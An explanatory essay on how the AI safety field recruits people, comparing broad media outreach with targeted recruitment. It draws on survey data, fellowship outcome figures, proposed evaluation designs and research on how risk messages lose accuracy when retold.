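# Broad public outreach or targeted recruitment: how to find AI safety researchers

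## What are the two approaches, and why do people disagree about them?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of it. Technical researchers try to understand what happens inside trained models, test models for dangerous abilities, or look for training methods that make models behave as intended. Others work on regulation, standards, forecasting and advocacy. Both groups work at AI companies, government institutes, universities and many small nonprofits.

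Many AI safety researchers want more colleagues. Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or coordination of people in a field, rather than doing its research. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, counts workshops, competitions, fellowships and online resources as field-building in *Field Building Projects*. Field-builders disagree about where to look for people. Some favour broad outreach, which is communication open to anyone, such as videos, podcasts, popular books, news coverage and open online courses. Others favour targeted recruitment, which means approaching people chosen for their skill or position, such as machine learning researchers or students at selected universities.

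### How big the field is

The newest itemised count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He listed organisations and estimated how many full-time jobs' worth of safety work each one did. His total was about 1,100 workers, 600 technical and 500 non-technical, compared with 400 in his 2022 estimate. The largest technical employers on his list include the UK's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40) and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (31). Most of the technical organisations have ten people or fewer.

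The figure is rough and could be too high or too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected in the comments that the method counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do the same work under another name. The researcher also thought the centre had 18 technical staff, while McAleese had counted 10. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that McAleese had counted 25 people there, but that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant questions. So 1,100 is best read as the size of the self-described field in autumn 2025. McAleese's fitted growth rates are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, which give a projection of 1,400 to 1,500 people by the end of 2026.

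AI safety is a small field, which matters for the argument about recruitment because a few hundred entrants, good or bad, would change it.

### From first hearing to a job

Field-builders describe entry as a funnel, a series of stages from first hearing of a subject to working in it, with fewer people at each stage. Someone comes across the idea, reads more, perhaps joins a student group or takes a course, builds the skills, and applies for a training place and then a job. The usual training place is a fellowship, a selective and usually paid programme of some months in which newcomers work under an experienced mentor. MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London, is one of the largest. MATS (2026) advertised its autumn 2026 round as lasting ten weeks and paying $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and a separate computing budget.

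MATS has also published the lower part of its own funnel. These are the figures for its summer 2026 round, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored well enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview from at least one mentor's group | 519 | 23.6% |
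| Made at least one group's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Broad outreach and targeted recruitment both work above the first row of that table. They differ in how they fill it.

One example of broad outreach is AI in Context, a YouTube channel started in 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The organisation had spent more than a decade publishing newsletters, articles and podcasts. The channel's first long video dramatised *AI 2027*, a written scenario of very fast AI progress. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. In *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, Chana Messinger, who helps run the channel, reported that the video had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later put the count above 10 million. The video took about 450 staff hours to make and cost about $160,000, including staff time. Viewers watched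 for 1.4 million hours, a little over nine minutes per view. Messinger says the team has no good data on who watches or whether the video changes what they do, and has not decided what it wants viewers to do.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, a small nonprofit called Arkose emailed machine learning researchers, such as professors with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, to offer them one-to-one calls. Arkose explained in *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* that it restricted the calls to people with machine learning experience, chiefly professors, doctoral students and industry researchers. On each call, which lasted 37 minutes on average, a staff member introduced the catastrophic risks from AI, connected safety research to the researcher's own specialism, and went through suitable grants and jobs. If their interests matched, Arkose could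 introduce the researcher to one of 41 experts. It emailed between 200 and 500 people a week and 2.3% responded, or about five to twelve people. Arkose spoke to 311 people over the eighteen months, then closed because no funder would support it.

Those 311 calls add up to about 190 hours of conversation, compared with 1.4 million hours of watching. Nobody thinks an hour of each is worth the same, and much of the disagreement is about how large the difference is.

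### The case for each

The argument for targeted recruitment starts with how few people can do good research on how AI systems fail. Many of them are easy to find because their names are on conference papers, and writing to them costs less than broadcasting to millions in the hope of reaching them. A conversation also conveys the ideas more accurately, because the recruiter can respond to objections as they arise. An established researcher also influences what other people work on. A professor chooses what doctoral students study, reviews papers, sits on hiring committees, and makes a subject respectable to colleagues who would ignore a YouTube channel.

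*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* makes a political version of this argument. It leans towards talking to experts and policymakers before the public, arguing that a narrower audience makes it easier to keep the issue from becoming partisan and that lobbying officials is quicker than changing voters' minds. The post concedes that climate activism, a popular movement about a mainly future risk, counts against part of its case.

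Broad outreach reaches more people, including some whom nobody would have thought to approach. A recruiter working from a list can find only the kind of person the list was built to find. A search of conference authors would not have found John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production in Baltimore and, by his own account, knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Sherman now runs organisations that explain the danger to the general public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* tells his story, part of which critics of broad outreach might cite. CAIS hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down.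 He said he regretted the language.

Supporters of broad outreach also point to benefits that have little to do with research. The field employs policy staff and generalists (people who work in operations, management, programme-running or communications) as well as researchers. Governments may act sooner if voters care about AI safety. And recruiting from the same few departments and social circles could produce a monoculture, where people share so much background and belief that they tend to make the same mistakes.

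Both approaches can backfire. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists misrepresenting key ideas to broad audiences and alienating potential sympathisers among the possible harms. She still expects most careful efforts to do good. Arkose's staff, asked why funders had turned them down, guessed that the funders had a similar worry about targeted recruitment, that a clumsy approach might leave a senior researcher less interested than before.

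### How opinion shifted

AI safety inherited much of its early caution about publicity from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and that provided much of the field's funding and recruits. EA had had bad experiences with the press. Its advocates had given interviews about "earning to give", the idea that some people do most good by taking a well-paid job and donating, and got headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." In May 2017 Kerry Vaughan set out the lesson in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. Fidelity here is how much of an idea's content and qualifications survives when someone passes it on. Vaughan ranked long personal conversations high on fidelity and arguments on Twitter very low, and wrote that this reasoning had made the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in the movement, sceptical of the mass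 media. According to *Revisiting EA's media policy* (2022), EA's caution towards the media probably predated Vaughan's document.

People in AI safety had a further reason to keep quiet, because warnings about a powerful technology also advertise it. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of machines cleverer than people, helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. People in the field therefore preferred to work through researchers, executives and officials they could reach directly, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game".

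From about 2020 to 2022, recruitment ran mostly through student groups, reading courses and invitation-only workshops, several of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. Stanford students started MATS in this period. Bergal's impression is that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023 than do now, and that newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly. Arkose's calls to established researchers began at the end of 2023.

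That same year, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. The article is a clear example of catastrophe framing, which presents AI chiefly as a threat of human extinction or similar disaster. After that, the turn to large audiences sped up. 80,000 Hours moved into video in 2025. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and met with Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. An eight-week fellowship now trains people to make AI safety content for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

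Targeted recruitment has continued in the meantime, and some programs now recruit older people. By November 2026, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) had added listings for a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals.

### Four things that get confused

A programme can reach more people without admitting more of them, but people on both sides often argue as if a wide audience meant a low standard of entry. For example, Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the MATS fellowship, wrote in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings, a coding test and later job placements all pointed to rising technical ability. Kidd has an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no plots.

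It helps to separate reach (who hears the message) from admission (who gets a place). Arkose closely controlled its reach, but it gave advice and didn't admit anyone to a program. The video's makers controlled neither. Anyone can apply to MATS, but it rejects most applicants.

Performance, meaning how well people do once admitted, is also a separate matter, because no selection process is perfect. A process's selection accuracy is the correlation between the scores it gives applicants and how well they later perform. The common fear about broad outreach is dilution, where recruiting more widely lowers the average quality or understanding of entrants. Whether this happens depends on who applies, how many places there are and how accurate the selection is, and a programme can change the last two without changing its publicity. Student groups, online forums and protest movements are more exposed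 to dilution because they do little or no selection.

Broad outreach also affects the people who never apply, who are nearly the whole audience. It may win votes for regulation, turn AI safety into a partisan issue, or persuade an ambitious reader to start an AI company. A fellowship's admissions data doesn't capture these effects, and someone could reasonably want more broad outreach even if they think it is a poor way to find researchers.

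### Where the next dollar goes

The two approaches combine easily. In Marius Hobbhahn's first week of university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*. He took a machine learning degree to prepare for safety work, started a doctorate, got a personal grant, went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. His path into the field included a mass-market book, a personal nudge and a selective fellowship. Coefficient Giving's field-building team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025, funds both kinds of work, and Bergal's list of what she wants to see next includes videos for new audiences and workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics.

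Hardly anyone, then, wants to abolish either approach. People disagree about whether the next dollar, or the next hour of a capable person's time, should go to another video or another round of calls, given what already exists. The published viewing figures don't settle this, because they don't show how many viewers go on to work in AI safety. If one in ten thousand of the video's 8.9 million views led to someone working in the field, the video would add 890 people, four-fifths of McAleese's 2025 total. At one in a million, it would add about nine.

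A funder wants to know the counterfactual effect of the video or the call, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Even a reliable conversion rate wouldn't measure this, because it would include some people who would have entered the field anyway.

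## How did people now in AI safety get there, and would they have come anyway?

Most evidence about how people reached AI safety comes from surveying them. The top answer varies between surveys, mainly because the questions differed. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

### Where people first heard of it

The most detailed survey dates from 2020. Open Phil (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving) asked how people had come to do "longtermist priority work", meaning work it considered important for humanity's long-run future. That included AI risk, biosecurity and enlarging the effective altruism movement, so the results are not about AI safety alone. Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they thought promising, most of whom had come to their notice since mid-2017. Only invited people could take part, and 217 of the 242 invited replied.

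Eli Rose, one of the survey's two designers, asked respondents for their "origin story" and how they first learned about EA or related ideas, then sorted the answers by source. The most common source was a personal contact, for about a quarter of respondents. This excludes cases where Rose gave the credit to something else, such as a book that a friend mentioned in passing and the respondent read and loved. Counting every case in which someone the respondent knew played any part gives 36%, or 79 people. Podcasts accounted for about 2%. The median age at which respondents first learned about these ideas was 20, and the median year was 2015.

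Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has surveyed the effective altruism community more widely. In its *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people answered the question "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" by picking one source from a list. Another question let them tick everything that had been important in getting them involved. More than 3,500 people took the next round, which Sleegers and Moss wrote up in *EA Survey 2022*, and about 2,100 took the round after that.

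| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First heard from** | | | |
| Personal contact | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Book, article or blog post | 9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| **Important for getting involved** | | | |
| 80,000 Hours | just over 50% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Personal contact | 35.4% | 44.0% | 45% |

The careers charity 80,000 Hours does far better on the second question, partly because people typically ticked about three answers. It also helped recruit the respondents, a quarter of whom reached the 2020 questionnaire through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded that quarter, the charity's share of first contacts fell from 12.8% to about 8%, and the share calling it important fell to about 45%. This over-corrects, because people who found the movement through 80,000 Hours are also more likely to hear about a survey there,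 but it shows how much a result can depend on who distributes the survey.

Podcasts are the closest thing in these surveys to a test of broad outreach. They introduced 3% of the respondents who had joined before 2017 and 15.2% of those who joined in 2020. Most of the rise came from the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, who interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill that year and publicly took a giving pledge. Sleegers and Moss reported, in answer to a reader, that Harris's show still accounted for 62.6% of the podcasts that respondents named in 2022. By 2024, podcasts were less important among the newest members. A broadcast can evidently bring in many people quickly, but because one host dominates these figures, they are little help in predicting how many people another show would bring in.

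In the 2024 round, researchers also tried to measure how much outreach of any kind mattered. They read 1,196 descriptions of first contact and judged that 31.2% followed active promotion, such as an advertisement or a group's event. In another 24%, people found something the community had made, for example by searching the web for ethical careers. The other 44.8% involved neither, as when a friend brought the subject up.

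All of this concerns effective altruism, in which AI safety is one cause among several, and fewer newcomers to AI safety seem to arrive that way than before 2023. Ryan Kidd of MATS has given a more direct account of where his fellowship's applicants come from. He was answering a critic who thought that student EA clubs supplied most new researchers. In what was then the latest application round, Kidd wrote, the main sources were, in order:

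1. personal recommendations
2. posts on X
3. the AI Safety Fundamentals online courses
4. LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place
5. 80,000 Hours
6. AI safety student groups

Kidd added that undergraduates made up only about 20% of fellows over the previous four or so programmes, and that about half of the people MATS accepted were working professionals. He ranked the recruitment channels without giving percentages, and his ranking covers applicants, most of whom MATS rejects. The ranking also doesn't clearly favour either broad outreach or targeted recruitment. A personal recommendation is about as targeted as recruitment gets, while X is open to anyone, although the people who see a post there about a research fellowship probably already follow AI researchers.

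### First contact, biggest influence, and the job

The 217 respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* most often named a personal contact as their introduction. But when they listed, in their own words, the few things that had influenced them most, they named EA groups far more often than any other influence the survey tracked (Rose, 2021).

Much of that influence came from groups at a few universities. Rose combined how many respondents each group had helped with how much it had helped them, and found that university groups accounted for 64% of the total. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 44%. Their share was 53% when Open Phil weighted respondents by its advisers' guesses about the value of their careers. These groups were older than most, so they had more time to produce established people. Some respondents had also run the groups they praised,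 and said this was part of what had changed them.

Getting a job also depends on becoming known and trusted by employers. Of the 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025, 30 credited the fellowship with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor, while 32 credited it with better research or technical skills and 13 with individual support from staff. References also matter for getting into MATS. *10.0 process & design questions*, MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 applications, found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was associated with a 12.4% increase in the chance that a mentor would rank the applicant, more than any other kind of reference. Some of that increase may arise because strong applicants find such references easier to get.

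Hanna, an invented researcher, hears a podcast interview about AI risk at nineteen, finds it interesting and does nothing about it. Two years later a flatmate takes her to a university discussion group. She ends up running it, and switches from physics to machine learning. She applies for a fellowship and is rejected, so she spends some months helping a researcher at a safety nonprofit, who writes her a reference, and she gets in on her second attempt. Her mentor then recommends her to an employer.

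Hanna's survey answer depends on the question. She would tick "podcast" for where she first heard of AI safety, name the group as her biggest influence, and credit the fellowship or her mentor with getting her the job. The funders of the podcast, the group and the fellowship can each count her as a success, so anyone who adds up their reports can count her three times.

None of her answers gives the counterfactual effect, either. The flatmate would still have knocked on her door if she had never heard the podcast. Without the flatmate, she might now be a physicist. If she hadn't done the fellowship, she might have got the same job a year later, found a different job, or given up. The flatmate may also have first heard of AI risk from a YouTube video, which Hanna's answers wouldn't include. Personal contact tops the first-contact lists, but much of it could be an indirect result of broad outreach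 or, equally, of recruiters' work.

### The people missing from the surveys

Everyone who answered these questions had stayed in AI safety long enough to be asked, so the answers are subject to survivorship bias. Suppose a video attracts 1,000 people to AI safety and 990 of them leave, some of them annoyed, while a lecture course attracts 20 and 10 leave. A survey would find ten people from each route, and the two would look equally good. This matters for recruitment because one of the main fears about broad outreach is that it puts off people who would have responded well to a better introduction, and surveys about how people got into the field don't reach them.

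The Open Phil sample is an extreme case. Open Phil's advisers picked people who already looked successful, and Open Phil expected to have missed many others, including anyone its advisers didn't know. A sample chosen this way probably overstates the importance of knowing someone well connected. Respondents also seem to have taken two to four years from first hearing of the ideas to being noticed by an adviser, so a similar survey today would show little of the effect of the 2025 videos.

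Differences between groups who joined at different times are hard to interpret for the same reason. If people who arrived through podcasts leave faster than people who arrived through friends, podcasts will look less important among those who joined earlier, even if they introduced just as many people back then. Rethink Priorities warned readers about this, as did Sleegers and Moss.

A route may also have a low share because few people have tried it. Arkose spoke to only 311 researchers, so it could have converted a high proportion of them and still not ranked near the top of any list.

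### What programmes say about their graduates

Fellowships and courses can provide better evidence than a survey of the whole field, because they know who took part. MATS has published more than most. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of those eligible, answered a questionnaire. MATS reported that 49% of respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control (research on making models behave as intended, or on limiting the harm if they don't) and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. The true share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 54% who didn't answer did such work, to 90%, if all of them did.

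Asked about the counterfactual, 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a low bar, and MATS combined the two answers in its headline figure. Smaller shares thought MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%). Thirty percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. There is little evidence about people whom programmes put off, but one respondent said MATS had made them feel out of place in the community and less interested in it.

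More recent figures are higher. Kidd has put the share of pre-2025 alumni working on AI safety at 80%, and the share who had founded organisations or teams at 10%. MATS gave similar figures when it advertised its summer 2026 round, by which time it had trained 446 fellows. The 2025 alumni survey is harder to use. MATS's summary says that between 50% and more than 80% of respondents, depending on the cohort, worked at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying table gives 83% to 100%. Participation was voluntary, and MATS (2026) advised its staff to treat the results as an upper bound.

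BlueDot Impact, which runs the AI Safety Fundamentals courses and has raised $35 million, has said that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. It published the figure without defining an impactful role, giving the number of graduates or explaining how it counted. A former head of the courses wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers can never know which later steps the course caused. LASR Labs, a London research fellowship, has advertised that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship did give its denominator, 58 of 83 alumni, in an appeal to donors.

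ML4Good, which runs training camps, published an impact assessment in 2026 after criticism of the whole field's record. It reported a response rate, tried to account for non-respondents, and gave the full cost of each outcome. It had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, but not before the camps. Like everyone else, it had no comparison group, but it said it would try to add one for its next cohort.

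The criticism came from an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, who audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort started. Yet most of these programmes score their applicants, turn away a large majority of them and keep their contact details, so they already have what they need for a comparison.

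The auditor also argued that a placement adds to the field only if the graduate would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If Hanna's employer had a second candidate just as strong, her fellowship changed who got the job but not the size of the field, though the losing candidate might have gone to another safety employer or left the field. To settle this, someone would have to ask hiring managers, not alumni, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the person they hired had never applied.

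### Comparing people just above and just below the line

The auditor's main proposal uses records that already exist. Its technical name is a regression discontinuity design, and social scientists have used it on early-career research grants and on a start-up accelerator. Applied to a fellowship it would go like this:

1. Take the scores that applicants received and find the score at which offers stopped.
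2. Choose an outcome and publish the choice before looking at any results. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
3. Look up everyone near the line on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Ideally the person doing this doesn't know who got in.
4. Plot the outcome against the score and measure any jump at the line.

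Let Y be 1 if a person works in the field at eighteen months and 0 if not, let s be the person's score, and let c be the cutoff. The effect at the cutoff is the average of Y as s approaches c from above, minus the average of Y as s approaches c from below. If 70% of people just above the cutoff work in the field and 55% of those just below it do too, the programme raised the chance by 15 percentage points. The 70% figure alone would overstate the effect, because it includes people who would have entered the field anyway.

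The method works if people just above and just below the selection cutoff are nearly interchangeable. This seems likely, since even careful assessors change their minds about promising juniors. The method doesn't require a survey or disrupt a cohort, but a programme that collected scores to choose fellows would need new consent, or some other legal basis, to use those scores to study careers.

Small numbers are a bigger obstacle. In its summer 2026 round, MATS made 126 offers, and another 63 people were on at least one mentor's list but got no offer. If a study compared those 63 with the 63 weakest people who got offers, and about 60% of both groups would be in the field anyway, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points or more (by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level). Five rounds of that size would lower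 this to about 11 points. Most other programmes are much smaller, which is why the auditor wanted them to pool their data. A study that is too small could easily find no effect even when the programme works, and a careless reader would take that as proof of failure.

MATS gives most applicants a numerical score, which it uses to decide who may apply to mentors. But MATS found that mentors almost never rank the people who only just qualify, so applicants just above the cutoff are almost as unlikely to get a fellowship as those just below it. The useful comparison would be between the last person on each mentor's list to get an offer and the next person down, with the pairs from all the lists combined.

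Some rejected applicants also apply again. In that round, 569 people had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some of the narrowly rejected applicants in any comparison will therefore get into the same fellowship a year later, or into another one. The standard remedy is to keep everyone in the group set by the first decision. The study then measures the effect of being accepted now rather than rejected now, which will usually be smaller than the effect of doing a fellowship compared with never doing one.

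### Drawing lots

Admitting applicants by lottery would give a cleaner answer. A programme could shortlist, say, twice as many acceptable applicants as it has places, choose among them at random, and follow both groups for several years. Because only chance separates the groups, any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the programme. In a milder version, the programme admits its clear favourites outright and draws lots only among applicants it can't tell apart.

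One participant, who works in global health, called choosing by lottery a bit savage at a critical point in someone's career, because the best applicant in the pool could miss out. Another replied that the order among the top candidates is already mostly random, and that an announced lottery might feel fairer than a ranking nobody can defend. The programme could give the losers a certificate saying they had reached the final draw.

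Kidd thought a lottery would do more harm than good. He expects human-level AI within a few years, so a cohort of slightly worse fellows could do lasting damage, chiefly by wasting the best mentors' time. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them work with someone they don't want. The results would also come late, because the outcomes he cares about most, such as new research organisations, tend to appear six to eighteen months after the programme ends.

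These are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort. They are weaker reasons not to hold a lottery among people whom a mentor already considers equally acceptable, and they hardly count against looking up what happened to past applicants who narrowly missed a place, since that would not change who gets one. The auditor made this last point in reply, and added that a shortage of time was a reason to prefer the retrospective study. Delay is also less of a problem for that study, because MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22 and eighteen months have long since passed for most of its cohorts.

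Kidd had a different objection, that MATS mainly tries to speed people up. It selects the strongest applicants it can find, many of whom would enter the field eventually, and gives them what they need to enter it sooner. Counting only people who would never have entered the field misses this. He's right, but a comparison group would help here as well. The date of a person's first job in AI safety is easy to find, and if fellows start work, say, eight months before applicants who were narrowly rejected, then MATS sped them up by eight months. At present MATS relies on alumni to guess how much sooner they started.

 

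Someone from ML4Good raised a harder problem, roughly estimating that the top three participants in a camp of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined. The camp, they said, exists mostly for those three, but a study of the cutoff leaves them out because it compares the fifteenth person with the sixteenth. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so a programme may make its largest difference near the cutoff. Nobody has data on this. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which he founded, would not exist without MATS. If that is true, the effect on one fellow could outweigh a whole cohort's worth of small effects near the cutoff, and a cutoff study would have missed it. Such a study would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it would be much less useful for deciding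 whether the programme should exist.

People also disagreed about who should do the evaluation. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed internal assessments of MATS, and doubted that outsiders would do better without deep knowledge of AI safety. Others replied that a funder choosing between grants does a different job from an evaluator measuring effects, and that nobody can check or learn from an unpublished assessment. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable and said he would fund one himself if not for the conflict of interest.

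### What could a study show about media?

Fellowship organizers can compare the applicants they accepted with those they rejected, but a YouTube channel has no list of people who nearly watched a video. Fellowship studies can't measure a video's effect either, because applicants on both sides of the cutoff had already found the field. If a video brought in half of them, its effect is the same in both groups and cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's results from the other's.

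Such a study could still provide indirect evidence about media if programmes recorded how each applicant first heard of AI safety. It could then measure the jump at the cutoff separately for people who came through a video and people who came through a friend. Applicants with friends in the field probably have other ways in. If a fellowship place makes more difference to applicants without such friends, then a video that sends outsiders to apply is worth more than its share of placements suggests. The comparison would need far more applicants than one programme has.

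Measuring a video's effect would require varying who sees it. For example, a channel could advertise the video in a random half of university towns and compare course sign-ups and fellowship applications between the two halves. New researchers would probably be too rare to compare, since even a video with millions of views may yield only a handful, scattered across the world and over several years. The study would have to count earlier steps, such as applications, and rely on an existing estimate of how many applicants go on to work in the field. It would also miss the video's effect on people in towns without the advertising who heard about it from friends.

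Targeted recruiters can more easily test whether people would have come anyway. Arkose worked from lists of named researchers, so it could have emailed a random half of each list and looked up the publications of both halves two years later. Because only 2.3% of recipients responded, it would have needed long lists, but the names were available. A funder who insists on this standard of proof will therefore tend to favour targeted recruitment, whether or not it works better.

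## Does a message about AI risk lose accuracy when it reaches a mass audience?

The number of people a video or a course brings in doesn't measure how well they understood the message. Some may join AI safety with a wrong idea of it. Others may reject a garbled version and never look at the real one. The best-known argument for avoiding mass media because of this risk is Kerry Vaughan's fidelity model, which was about effective altruism but applies to any argument that is hard to summarize.

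### The fidelity model

Vaughan compared the loss of fidelity to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and the last one announces something absurd. If the players wrote the message down they would garble it less, and if they forwarded an email they wouldn't garble it at all. So the loss depends on the channel. Vaughan judged channels by four features:

- breadth, or how many ideas there is room for
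- depth, or how fully someone can explain each one
- feedback, or whether the speaker finds out what the listener has misunderstood
- environment, or whether people in that setting are inclined to change their minds

Twitter arguments do badly on all four, while long conversations and conferences lasting several days do well.

Vaughan thought that an argument loses much of its accuracy before anyone retells it, when a speaker has to fit many connected ideas into a small space. The case for earning to give had filled a 15-page journal article and a 100-page master's thesis, and part of it concerned who would take the well-paid job if you didn't. Newspapers had room only for the advice. Retelling then reduces accuracy further. If each person who passes an argument on keeps a share f of its qualifications, fⁿ of them remain after n retellings. For example, if each person keeps 70%, about a third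 remain after three retellings.

Vaughan used a model from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, to argue that losing detail could lead to fewer recruits. The model separates how much people know about a set of ideas from how favourably they feel towards it. Someone who has come across only a poor version knows of the ideas without liking them, and may be harder to win over later. A newspaper article could therefore add supporters this year and still reduce the number who ever join. The argument assumes that many people would like the ideas if they understood them, which Vaughan thought plausible but didn't show.

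The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* recommends moving away from the mass media and towards spreading ideas in person, locally and in detailed research articles. The organisation also thought it was harder to make people sympathetic than to make them aware, so it chose to tell more to people who were already sympathetic. This supports targeted recruitment but does not rule out publicity, and the paper also recommends thinking about how to keep the nuance on any platform.

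### One forecast, retold three times

*AI 2027* began as a set of forecasts of when AI would reach certain milestones, such as outperforming human programmers. Each forecaster spread their probabilities over many years.

*AI 2027* was itself the first retelling, since it turned those spreads into a story with a date in its title. Eli Lifland, a co-author, described the process in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). On the large questions, he and his co-authors tried to write down what they thought most likely, but they then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to choose what goals the AIs in the story would end up with, and Lifland recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

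Newspapers retold the AI 2027 forecast again when its authors published a new forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, written by the same authors, lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and elsewhere that they say contain substantial errors. The articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Forecasts like these have a long tail of late dates, so the median falls later than the most likely year. Suppose the old forecast had a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2030, and the new median is 2032. The median has moved by two years, but the newspapers' comparison gives five. Some articles also attributed Lifland's numbers to his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, because the project's website displayed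 Lifland's by default. The authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't published the comparable figures prominently, and they changed the website.

The third retelling was the *Guardian*'s headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The headline kept the word "possible", but it turned a forecast about what AI will be able to do into one man's timeline for extinction. It left out the range of dates, the difference between a median and a most likely year, and the disagreement among the authors, all of which a machine learning researcher would need to judge the forecast.

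Other claims have less detail to lose. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that there was a strong chance of everyone dying in the immediate future (Kohout, 2026, *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*). He then told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, which is close to his original warning. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus responded with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). In the headline, he denies a stronger claim than Coxon made. In the article, he was more careful, and complained that the media rarely separate what Coxon knew from what he was speculating about. But he mainly objected to the forecast, which television had conveyed fairly accurately, and conveying a claim accurately does not make it correct.

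### Does a bad first impression last?

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) reports an experiment in which people in chains of ten passed along messages about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and they ended up different in different chains. People passed on their sense of the danger more faithfully than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already believed.

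Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, also tested whether returning to the original source corrects the distortion. They put 154 people into 14 chains, half on nuclear energy and half on food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles containing equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person, and so on down the chain. About 36% of statements were lost at each step. At that rate, about one in six would survive four retellings. Negative statements made up 74% of the total in the nuclear chains, compared with 65% in the chains about food additives, a less frightening subject.

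At the sixth position, each chain split in two. One person saw only the previous message, while another saw that message and the original articles. Seeing the originals cut the rate of distortion from 61% to 20%. It had no detectable effect on how negative the new message was, although with seven chains on each subject, Jagiello and Hills could have detected only a large effect. People who already knew more about the subject wrote less negative messages.

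If AI risk works the same way, a recruit who arrives through a garbled video and then takes a course will probably learn the correct facts but may stay alarmed. Whether that is a bias depends on how alarmed people ought to be, which AI researchers disagree about. A fellowship applicant will also have months of reading in which to correct mistakes. Vaughan's argument depends much more on people who never look into the subject again, such as a professor who sees the *Guardian* headline and decides that the whole field is cranks, and nobody has counted how many such people there are.

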